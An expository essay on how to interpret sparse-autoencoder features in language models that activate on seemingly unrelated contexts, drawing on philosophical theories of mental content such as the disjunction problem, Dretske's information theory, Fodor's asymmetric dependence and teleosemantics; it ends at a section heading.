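# What a Learned Feature Represents When It Is Active in Seemingly Unrelated Contexts

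## Features, labels and the problem of mixed contexts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers choose how to train it without specifying what it will learn, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the inside of such networks to find out what they have learned. Much of this work concerns features, which are internal units of a model, usually directions in the space of its internal states. A feature is active to some degree, often zero, at each token (word or word fragment) the model processes. Researchers usually guess what a feature represents by collecting the texts in which it is active and looking for a common subject, but sometimes none is obvious.

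Take a constructed example. One feature is active when a penitent confesses to a priest, a traveller fills in a customs declaration, a patient tells a doctor about drug use, an engineer reports a fault to a regulator and a pupil owns up to a teacher. It is inactive on recipes, match reports and nearly everything else. An analyst now has to give it a label, a few words that serve as a hypothesis about what it represents. At least four hypotheses fit the five contexts:

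- The single-concept reading: the feature stands for disclosure to an authority. In every case somebody gives information to a person or body with the standing to act on it. "Guilt" would fit less well, since the traveller may have nothing to hide and the engineer may be reporting someone else's mistake.
- The disjunctive reading: the feature stands for two or more separate things, perhaps religious confession and official paperwork, which happen to share a unit.
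- The surface reading: the feature tracks words such as "declare" and "report", or an official register, and no shared meaning. If so, it should also be active on "declare a variable" in a programming manual.
- The artefact reading: the analyst's method has put the unit together wrongly, by gluing pieces of the network's own representations together or cutting one in the wrong place.

Real cases give some support to both of the first two possibilities. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that is active in contexts including subway choke points, the approaches to bridges, an underwater tunnel and an aqueduct near Wrexham. They plausibly label it "transit infrastructure". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat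 legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that excite the neuron strongly and saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets in them. They concluded that the neuron was not picking up anything cats and cars have in common.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically in the thousands. Each layer then adds to these numbers. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information already there. The running total at a given layer is the token's activation vector, $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^d$. Because attention brings in information from the context, the vector for "declare" in a customs form differs from the one in a news story about a war. A feature that is active on the word could therefore represent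 the word itself, the context, or a mix of the two.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ in the $d$-dimensional space of the vector $\mathbf{x}$. Under this hypothesis, the projection $\boldsymbol{\phi}^\top\mathbf{x}$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ to $\mathbf{x}$ pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weaker claim that some concepts work this way, but list counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do.

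Individual neurons, each a single coordinate of a layer, are poor candidates for such directions because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues (2020), who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

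The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Suppose 100 other concepts are present at full strength. Their contributions to the projection for a given concept partly cancel and add up to roughly 0.1, against a signal of 1, so the projection still shows whether that concept is present. With 10,000 present at once, the noise would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the concepts occur at any one moment. Text is sparse in this sense because a given passage, such as a customs form, involves few of the concepts a model represents.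 The drawback is that each neuron takes part in a great many directions and looks polysemantic when examined alone.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic units can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation that matters for the disjunctive reading. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The loss is lower with the mixed neuron even if A and B have nothing in common. So training for prediction can by itself produce a unit that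 stands for "A or B", without any mistake by the analyst.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a feature

If the useful directions are not the neurons, somebody has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors out of a few items from a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues use the following form. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

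$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each in proportion to its feature's activity, together with a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

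Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, and so keeps most features at zero. It includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match.

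In the running example, with invented numbers, the encoder's offset might be −2.0. At "confessed", in the scene with the priest, the product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 3.1, so the feature's activity is 1.1. On the customs form the product is 2.4 and the activity is 0.4. In a recipe the product is 1.2, so adding the offset gives a negative number and the feature is off. The offset works as a threshold, and its learned value determines which weak cases appear among the contexts an analyst sees.

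Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A Top-k SAE, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest activities and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

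Neither term of the loss depends on meaning or on what the rest of the model does with the vector, so the artefact reading is a serious one. Suppose two concepts nearly always occur together, such as "somebody discloses something" and "an official is present", and the model represents them as two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature pointing along the diagonal rebuilds the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which gives a lower penalty. The SAE may therefore learn one feature where the model has two.

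It can also make a single concept look inconsistent. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive in cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. In their example, a feature for words starting with S is inactive on "short", and a feature for that word is active instead. If the running example's dictionary also had a feature for airport paperwork, the general feature might be inactive on most customs forms but active on a few odd ones, and an analyst could easily mistake the remaining examples for an unrelated mix.

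The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting point and its training data. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur, though frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a finding that SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. It also cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, and GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

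However, a unit that matches several descriptions is not necessarily defective. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses a feature that matches the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". The feature could be polysemantic, or it could represent the yellow that all three share, while other features represent the body part. Similarly, a feature that is active in contexts involving a priest and a customs officer might represent the disclosure common to both.

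The artefact reading has a further difficulty, since "put together wrongly" suggests that there is a right way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. The artefact reading survives in a more modest form, in which calling a feature an artefact means that it vanishes on retraining or doesn't help to predict or change what the model does. A feature is not an artefact merely because another dictionary would have divided the features differently.

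### Vehicle and content

The four readings are about what the feature represents, a question the word "feature" tends to obscure. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is whatever it represents. On a map, the blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content might be a bridge, a language, or disclosure to an authority.

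Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, shows how interpretability research conflates vehicles with contents, and *Zoom In* is one of his main examples. Olah and colleagues use "features" to mean vehicles when they write that "Features are connected by weights", since weights connect parts of a network. But they also write that the cat-and-car neuron is not responding to "some subtle shared feature", and here "feature" means a property that cats and cars might have in common, which is a possible content.

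The ambiguity matters in the running example, where we ask whether the thing active in the confessional and at customs is one feature. It is one vehicle, since the dictionary has a single entry for it, but whether it has one content is the question this report addresses. Anyone who confuses the two senses will conclude that the unit stands for one thing because it is one unit.

Some definitions settle the question too early in another way. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as fundamental units of representation that cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. Barez and colleagues tie each feature to a concept, and require that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect its expression. On either definition, a unit that stood for two unrelated things would not be a proper feature, which rules out the disjunctive reading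 by stipulation. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to call an SAE's units "latents" for this sort of reason. Here "feature" means only the vehicle, which leaves open whether it has one content, several or none.

Barez and colleagues point out that a concept need not have a natural description in human language. The single-concept reading could therefore be true of a feature even if no analyst or automated labeling model can find a good phrase for it, so failing to name what the contexts share is weak evidence that they share nothing.

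Even a complete list of the contexts in which a feature is active would not settle what it represents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a broad unit as approximately the union of several narrower ones, and the cases they cover are related in the same way. The cases of disclosure to an authority are the confessions, customs declarations, reports to regulators and so on, so "disclosure to an authority" picks out the same texts as "a confession, or a customs declaration, or a report to a regulator, or...". The question of what would make the feature mean one rather than the other is a version of what philosophers call the disjunction problem.

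The answer matters in practice because developers can build monitors that alert them when particular features become active. Suppose a company wants to know when its model is about to report someone to an outside body. Its analysts first see the feature in the example of the engineer and the regulator, label it "whistleblowing" and set an alarm on it. If the feature actually represents disclosure to an authority, customs forms and medical histories will also trigger the alarm. If these ordinary disclosures outnumber whistleblowing 200 to 1, only about one alert in 200 will be genuine, even if the alarm never misses a real case. If the surface reading is right and the feature responds to words like "report" and "declare", programming manuals will trigger the alarm too, and it may miss a whistleblower who uses neither word. A wrong label does more harm when developers use it to edit the model.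 Barez and colleagues describe a method called PISCES that erases a concept by finding the features whose labels match it and reversing their contribution inside the model's weights. Using it to erase "whistleblowing" could make the model worse at helping a traveller through customs.

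## The disjunction problem and theories that look to causes

The simplest answer is that a feature represents whatever reliably makes it active. Philosophers proposed the same answer for states of mind decades ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current interest in the idea to Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 discussed a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Its likeness to her cannot be the reason, since it looks just as much like Trudy.

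*Covariance II* (Cummins, 1989) describes what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. On this theory, a particular occurrence of a mental symbol refers to what caused it, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. For a feature, the type is the entry in the SAE's dictionary, and an occurrence is the feature's activity at one token. The theory would be convenient for interpretability researchers, who could apply it with only a model and a collection of texts, but it makes misrepresentation impossible.

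### How the simple theory rules out error

Suppose a farmer has an internal state, C, that normally occurs when there is a cow in front of her. One dark night a horse causes it instead. Fodor's argument then runs as follows:

1. We want to say that the farmer mistook the horse for a cow. That requires C to mean "cow", so that this occurrence of C is false.
2. According to the theory, C means whatever reliably causes it.
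3. Horses on dark nights reliably cause C. Put another horse in the same field in the same light, and C will occur again.
4. So the property whose instances reliably cause C is that of being a cow or a horse in the dark.
5. The animal in the field has that property. C was true of it, and the farmer made no mistake.

This is the disjunction problem. Cummins points out that dismissing the horse as an unreliable cause doesn't solve it, because any cause becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail. He adds that some errors are systematic, as when somebody always mistakes shrews for mice.

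The argument applies to the feature that is active on confessions and customs forms. If it is also active on "declare a variable" in a programming manual, an analyst might want to call that a misfire. Under the simple theory there are no misfires, so the feature's content expands to include variable declarations. Because the theory yields a disjunctive reading whenever the contexts are mixed, that reading is not evidence that the feature really stands for two things. The theory would yield the same kind of result for a feature that stands for disclosure but sometimes responds to the wrong text.

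Some unwanted causes involve no mistake. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, somebody hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. The thought isn't false, but we don't want the question to be part of what the thought means. Similarly, a user might ask a language model what happens in a confessional. Nobody in the prompt is disclosing anything, but the feature could properly be active. In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) deny that "the disjunction problem" is a single problem.

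One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which would exclude horses in the dark. But Cohen, in *Information and Content*, objects that we can't specify normal conditions without already knowing the content. We have to look through a microscope to check for paramecia, for example, but that would be a bad way to check for aardvarks. The repair helps even less with a language model, because a programming manual is normal text and so wouldn't be excluded.

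### The distance problem

Even when the farmer is looking at a cow in daylight, the cow is only one link in a causal chain. It reflects light, the light forms an image on her retina, and the image leads to C. The distance problem, also called the distality problem, is to explain why C means the cow and not the retinal image. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish it from the disjunction problem by the candidate meanings involved. In the disjunction problem, the candidates are narrower and broader descriptions of the same link, such as "cow" and "cow or horse in the dark", while in the distance problem they are different links.

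For a language model, the causal chain has at least three links that could be the feature's content. In the example of the pupil who owns up to a teacher, the first link is the event itself, which may have involved a real pupil and a real teacher. The second is what the text says, that a pupil admitted something to a teacher. The third is the tokens, such as "owned" followed by "up". These links don't always occur together, since a novel can describe an admission that never happened, and a French translation describes the same admission in different tokens. The surface reading places the feature's content at the tokens. The single-concept and disjunctive readings of this example both place it further back, usually at what the text says, but disagree about how broad it is.

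In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske suggested a way to choose between links, which Cummins recounts. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards water without oxygen. With only this one sensor, there is little reason to say that the magnets indicate oxygen-free water rather than just the magnetic field, or the reverse. But suppose a creature has both a magnetic sensor and a temperature sensor, and either can change an internal state R that controls where it swims. R doesn't track the magnetic field alone or temperature alone, but in good conditions it does track oxygen-free water. One could still insist that R means "this magnetic reading or that temperature reading", but Dretske replies that if the creature can learn to use new cues, there is no fixed list of readings for R to mean.

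On this view, a feature that is active on "confessed", "came clean" and the French "avouer" is a better candidate for representing what the text says than a feature that depends on one word. In 2018, the philosopher Peter Schulte proposed a stricter test, which requires that the state be produced by a constancy mechanism, such as the visual process that keeps a person's apparent size steady as they walk away. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a feature whose activity stays level when the text is paraphrased. But *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that Schulte's proposal is largely a restricted version of Dretske's, with no argument for the restriction. Cummins objects that Dretske's own proposal does nothing to solve the disjunction problem. If mice and shrews both affect R through many channels, R could still mean "mouse or shrew".

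It turns out to be hard to solve both problems with statistics alone. Take an invented sample of 10,000 passages, of which 500 describe disclosure to an authority and another 500 contain variable declarations. The feature is active on 300 of the disclosures, 50 of the variable declarations and nothing else. There are two natural ways to pick its content:

| Candidate content | Pr(content given active) | Pr(active given content) |
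| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | 300/350 ≈ 0.86 | 300/500 = 0.60 |
| Variable declaration | 50/350 ≈ 0.14 | 50/500 = 0.10 |
| Disclosure or variable declaration | 350/350 = 1.00 | 350/1,000 = 0.35 |

If a feature's content is the candidate with the highest probability given that the feature is active, the content will be the disjunction rather than one of its parts. The disjunction is always at least as probable as any of its parts, because it covers everything they cover. An analyst who reads only the texts in which a feature is active is estimating this probability, so has no statistical reason to prefer the narrower label.

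The other rule picks the candidate that most reliably makes the feature active. Disclosure beats the disjunction on this rule, because including variable declarations lowers the rate at which the feature is active. However, a narrower candidate might do better. If 100 of the disclosures are confessions to a priest and the feature is active on 95 of them, this rule makes the content "confession to a priest" and counts the feature's activity on any customs form as a mistake. The philosopher Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory uses a similar rule but restricts the candidates to natural kinds, such as animal species. That excludes many gerrymandered candidates, but it also excludes disclosure to an authority, which isn't a natural kind.

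The rule also fails on the distance problem. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens, so the exact token sequence determines whether the feature is active. Given a sequence that activates the feature, the probability that it is active is 1, and no description of the subject matter can give a higher probability. Roche and Sober prove a more general result. They examine eight basic theories that assign content by probabilities alone, and 240 combinations of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some can handle the distance problem, but none can handle both.

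### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's theory is the best-known attempt to build content out of probabilities and then add something else. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$\Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Dretske defends the demand for certainty with the example of a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Somebody who draws a ball without looking doesn't know that it is red, so why say that they have the information that it is? A lower threshold would also let information leak away along a chain. If A is 91% likely given B, and B is 91% likely given C, then A may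 be less than 90% likely given C. Dretske answers the worry that nothing is ever certain by holding background conditions fixed, as engineers do when they assume that a gauge's spring won't break.

A signal carries many pieces of information at once. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and through that the information that somebody is pressing the button. In Dretske's terms, the second piece is nested in the first. He takes the content of a state to be the piece that is nested in no other.

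Since information of this sort is never false, Dretske still has to explain error. According to Cohen, he answers that a state's content depends only on the information it carries during a learning period. For example, a child learns to recognise cows in good light, with a teacher who makes sure the examples are clear. The content is fixed once the child has learned, so if a horse causes the same state on a dark night, the state falsely represents the horse as a cow.

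Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if the horse had appeared in the dark before the lessons finished, it would have caused the same state, so we could equally conclude that the child learned "cow or horse in the dark". Adding that the teacher meant the child to learn about cows doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning without appealing to anyone's intentions. Cohen reports a further objection from Barry Loewer, that a child can learn what "aardvark" means from pictures alone without thinking it means pictures of aardvarks.

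Fodor's first objection is much weaker for a trained network. Developers stop training at a definite step and fix the weights, and although they may train the model again later, each training period has a recorded start and end. His question about the horse is much more damaging. The training text mixed confessions, customs forms and programming manuals from the start, rather than introducing the manuals after the feature had settled on disclosure. If the finished feature is active on variable declarations that resemble those in the training text, it was almost certainly active on some of them before training ended. These declarations were actually present during learning, whereas Fodor only supposed that the child might have met a horse. So the probability of disclosure, given activity, was below 1 during the learning period, and the theory implies that the feature represents a disjunction.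 The theory can't appeal to a teacher either, because training scored the network's predictions of the next token, not whether this feature was active in the right places.

Applied strictly, the theory implies something even stranger, that the feature's content is just the set $S$ of token sequences that activate it. Activity guarantees that the current sequence belongs to $S$, and everything else that activity guarantees follows from that, so membership of $S$ is the one piece of information nested in no other. If $S$ contains only sequences from training, nearly every new prompt that activates the feature is an error, but if it contains every sequence that would activate the feature, no activation is an error.

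Dretske's distinction between lawful and accidental correlations remains useful. The thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at the same temperature, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder. In the training text, disclosures to authorities may nearly always come in formal language. Counting the contexts in which the feature is active won't show whether it depends on disclosure or on formal language, but rewriting them might. An analyst could put a customs declaration into slang and a recipe into formal language, and see which one activates the feature.

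### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses. Horses in the dark cause the farmer's state C only because they look like cows, and cows cause C. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too. But if the farmer learned to tell horses from cows at night, cows would still cause C. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state S means X if:

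1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything that is not an X also causes S, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence is synchronic, meaning that it holds in the system as it now is, however the system came to be that way.

The last condition deals with cases such as the aardvark pictures. A child may have needed the pictures to acquire the concept, but Fodor claims that once the child has it, the pictures cause the state only because aardvarks do. For a network, this means that the order in which the feature's responses appeared during training is irrelevant to its content. If the feature responded to confessions 10,000 steps before it responded to customs forms, that doesn't mean it represents confession.

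To apply the theory to the running example, we ask whether the feature would stop responding to customs forms if it no longer responded to confessions, and whether the reverse is true. The two answers can combine in four ways.

| Customs response without the confession response | Confession response without the customs response | What the theory implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishes | Remains | The feature means confession, and customs forms activate it by mistake |
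| Remains | Vanishes | The feature means customs declaration, and confessions activate it by mistake |
| Remains | Remains | Neither response is basic, as the disjunctive reading predicts |
| Vanishes | Vanishes | Neither "confession" nor "customs declaration" qualifies alone |

The single-concept reading predicts the bottom row if the network recognises all disclosures by a common route. Confessions and customs declarations would then both be correct uses, and neither would be a mistake that depends on the other. The important comparison would be between disclosures and something else, such as variable declarations. If researchers break the response to disclosures, the response to variable declarations should vanish too, but the response to disclosures should survive if they break only the response to variable declarations.

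Researchers can't remove one of the farmer's responses to see which others disappear, but they can try something similar in a network. They would start with the components upstream of the feature, such as attention modules and features in earlier layers. For each one, they would replace its output with its average over unrelated text and record how far the feature's input falls on a set of confessions. They would then look for the smallest group of components whose replacement stops the feature from activating on confessions, and test whether the feature still activates on customs forms with those outputs replaced. Afterwards, they would repeat the procedure starting from the customs forms. The group should be small because Fodor's question is about what would happen if one link broke and everything else stayed as similar as possible. Replacing random groups of the same size would provide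 a comparison. The researchers should also check that the model still predicts ordinary text well, because if it doesn't, they have damaged far more than one response.

The threshold in the SAE's encoder could easily mislead a researcher. In the invented numbers used earlier, the feature's input is 3.1 on the confession and 2.4 on the customs form, and the feature is active above 2.0. Suppose both inputs come from the same upstream source. Weakening that source enough to lower each input by 0.5 leaves the feature active on the confession, at 2.6, but silences it on the customs form, at 1.9. Lowering each input by 1.2 silences the feature on both. The customs response disappears first only because its input was weaker to begin with, but a researcher who records only whether the feature is on or off will conclude that the customs response depends on the confession response and not the reverse.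 The researcher therefore needs to measure the input before the threshold is applied.

Cummins raises a more basic difficulty about which causal link to break. Shrews cause the state that means "mouse" because shrews and mice both produce a mousey look, which causes the state. Breaking the link between the look and the state stops both animals from causing it, while breaking the link between one animal and the look stops only that animal from doing so. Neither kind of break gives an asymmetry. To get one, Fodor has to break the mouse's link after the look and the shrew's link before it. Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to using different rules for the two cases, but he doubts that the result still explains anything.

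The same thing would happen in a network where confessions and customs forms reach the feature through one shared component. Looking for the smallest break doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the answer may depend on how many separate routes lead from each kind of text to that component. Reporting the whole map of shared and separate routes would be better than reducing it to one of the four verdicts. A map with mostly shared routes would support the single-concept reading over the disjunctive one, provided the shared part isn't merely a detector for words like "declare".

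### Circularity and two-way dependence

Critics of Fodor have often argued that his theory is circular. It says that a fox's power to cause a chemical event in my brain depends on a dog's power to do so. The natural explanation is that the event means "dog" and I mistake foxes for dogs, but this relies on meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Cummins makes a similar complaint about the mechanism that connects a cat to the symbol for cats. On the computational view of the mind, that mechanism draws inferences from stored representations, so we can't understand it without already understanding representation.

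Fodor replies that it matters only that the reliable connection exists, not how the mind achieves it. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as whatever increases in water on a lighted stove. Such a definition picks something out without explaining what it is. Cohen describes two other replies from Fodor. Fodor sometimes treats the dependences as basic facts that need no further explanation. He also offers his conditions only as sufficient for content, so he has to show only how a state could mean something, not how human thoughts actually do.

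Circularity is less of a problem in a network, where one can explain a dependence by pointing to shared components and weights without mentioning what anything means. The choice of test cases can still introduce it. Fodor's laws hold only when other things are equal, and Cohen argues that which things must be equal depends on the content, as the microscope example suggests. An analyst who discarded every customs form on which the feature was inactive, on the grounds that the form wasn't "really" a disclosure, would be using the feature's label to choose the evidence for it.

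Other objections concern dependence that runs both ways. People once could not tell jadeite from nephrite and called both minerals jade. If jadeite had stopped causing the thought "jade", nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, so the thought meant neither one in particular. The Stanford entry argues that it could not have meant jade in general either, since breaking the response to either mineral would also break the response to jade. By that reasoning, a feature that detected every disclosure through one shared mechanism would have no content, which looks more like a fault in the theory than a discovery about the feature. Cummins imagines people who learn about shrews and then can no longer be sure whether they are seeing a shrew or a mouse, so both responses fail together. Fodor insists that the dependence is synchronic, which answers objections about how somebody learned a concept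 but does little to solve the problem of two things that the system cannot distinguish now.

The theory also has trouble with causes that bypass the senses. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could produce a brain state whether or not dogs can produce it. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent when they set a feature's value by hand, which works even if no text can activate the feature any more. We could count only causes that act through the input text, but that solves only part of the distance problem, and only by stipulation. If every disclosure reached the feature through a single phrase, Fodor's conditions would still make that phrase the feature's content. With many phrases, breaking the response to one leaves the others working, so no single response is basic and the theory may assign no content at all.

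### Landau and Keren on covariance

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply Fodor's problem to machine learning. They challenge the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that the representations of large models become more alike as the models improve because they all approach the structure of one underlying reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, in which researchers measure how similar each pair of inputs is in one model's activation space, do the same for another model, and check how well the two sets of similarities agree.

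Landau and Keren argue that evidence of this kind cannot determine what the models represent. It shows that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a state has one content rather than another, or which of its occurrences are errors. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, though some that were more local remained.

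The argument is about whole activation spaces, but it extends fairly easily to single features. A collection of texts in which a feature is active is also evidence of covariance, so even a complete collection would not establish what the feature represents.

The conclusion is too strong, though, if it is meant to cover every possible statistical theory. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with, error is obviously possible. A feature can be correlated with disclosure and still occasionally be active on a recipe. Such a theory may not give a sensible answer, since variable declarations in the invented sample above make up 5% of all passages and 14% of those that activate the feature, so they are positively correlated with it too. But covariance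 and error are compatible, and Roche and Sober's results show that some purely probabilistic rules can select a content over a broader disjunction. None of the rules they tested can do this and also get the distance right.

Covariance is still useful for testing labels under this argument, because evidence that could never establish a label can still refute it. If the feature is inactive on "declare a variable" and "report a temperature", the simplest surface reading is doubtful under any theory of content.

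Landau and Keren exempt experiments that change a network's internal workings from their criticism and ask for more of them. They name mechanistic interpretability as a way to find which components carry content and what they contribute to a task. Breaking upstream links partly does this, but it still concerns only what makes a feature active. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which discusses language models, reports that philosophers widely regard causal and informational relations as insufficient for content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) assigns content to an internal variable by its whole causal role, including its effects on the output. But it assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, so it doesn't solve the distance problem for either.

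Effects matter because two features with the same causes could change a model's output in different ways. Two models could each have a feature that is active on the same texts because of the same upstream causes. In one model, the feature makes words about consequences, such as "fine", "penance" and "investigation", more likely. In the other, it only makes the model use formal pronouns. A theory that bases content only on causes has to give both features the same content.

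## Theories that look to function and use

To give those two features different contents, a theory has to consider what happens after a feature becomes active. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with two people, one of whom wears prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for an object on the right. Intuitively, their visual system misrepresents the object's location. But its states carry just as much information about the object as the other person's do, so information alone can't explain why only one of them is wrong.

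### Millikan, Neander and the frog

Teleosemantics bases content on function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. On the usual view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out, an item's function is whatever effect led selection to preserve items of its kind. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a mental state can have the function of representing cows even when a horse seen at night causes it, which is how teleosemantics allows for error. Several philosophers count learning as a form of selection alongside natural selection, and Justin Garson suggests counting any process that retains some variants and drops others, even if nothing reproduces.

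The two best-known versions disagree about whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond such things are mostly flies, but the frog also snaps at pellets that an experimenter rolls past.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, a state's content depends on its consumers, meaning the systems that use it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the consumers are the nearby beavers, which dive for cover. The consumer of a frog's visual state is the frog's prey-catching system. The state's content is whatever had to be true on past occasions for snapping to help frogs survive, namely that there was food where the frog snapped. So the state means that there is frog food there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food. The state need not be reliable, since food only had to be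 present often enough for frogs to benefit.

Karen Neander looks instead to the system that produces the state. On her view, the state represents what selection favoured that system for responding to. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritious things. It responds to things that are small, dark and moving, so the state represents only those features. The frog is therefore right about a pellet that has them, but a frog with a damaged brain is wrong when it snaps at the experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander also has an answer to the distance problem. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the moving thing, not the other way round, so the state represents the thing.

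Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the theories disagree even more. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning, perhaps to watch the sun rise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. The state represents red on Neander's theory but the absence of snorf on Millikan's, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks this counts against Millikan's theory. Millikan accepts the result and asks how else a tortoise could think that food lies in a certain direction, since nourishment is invisible and can't cause a visual state.

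### Later layers as consumers, training as selection

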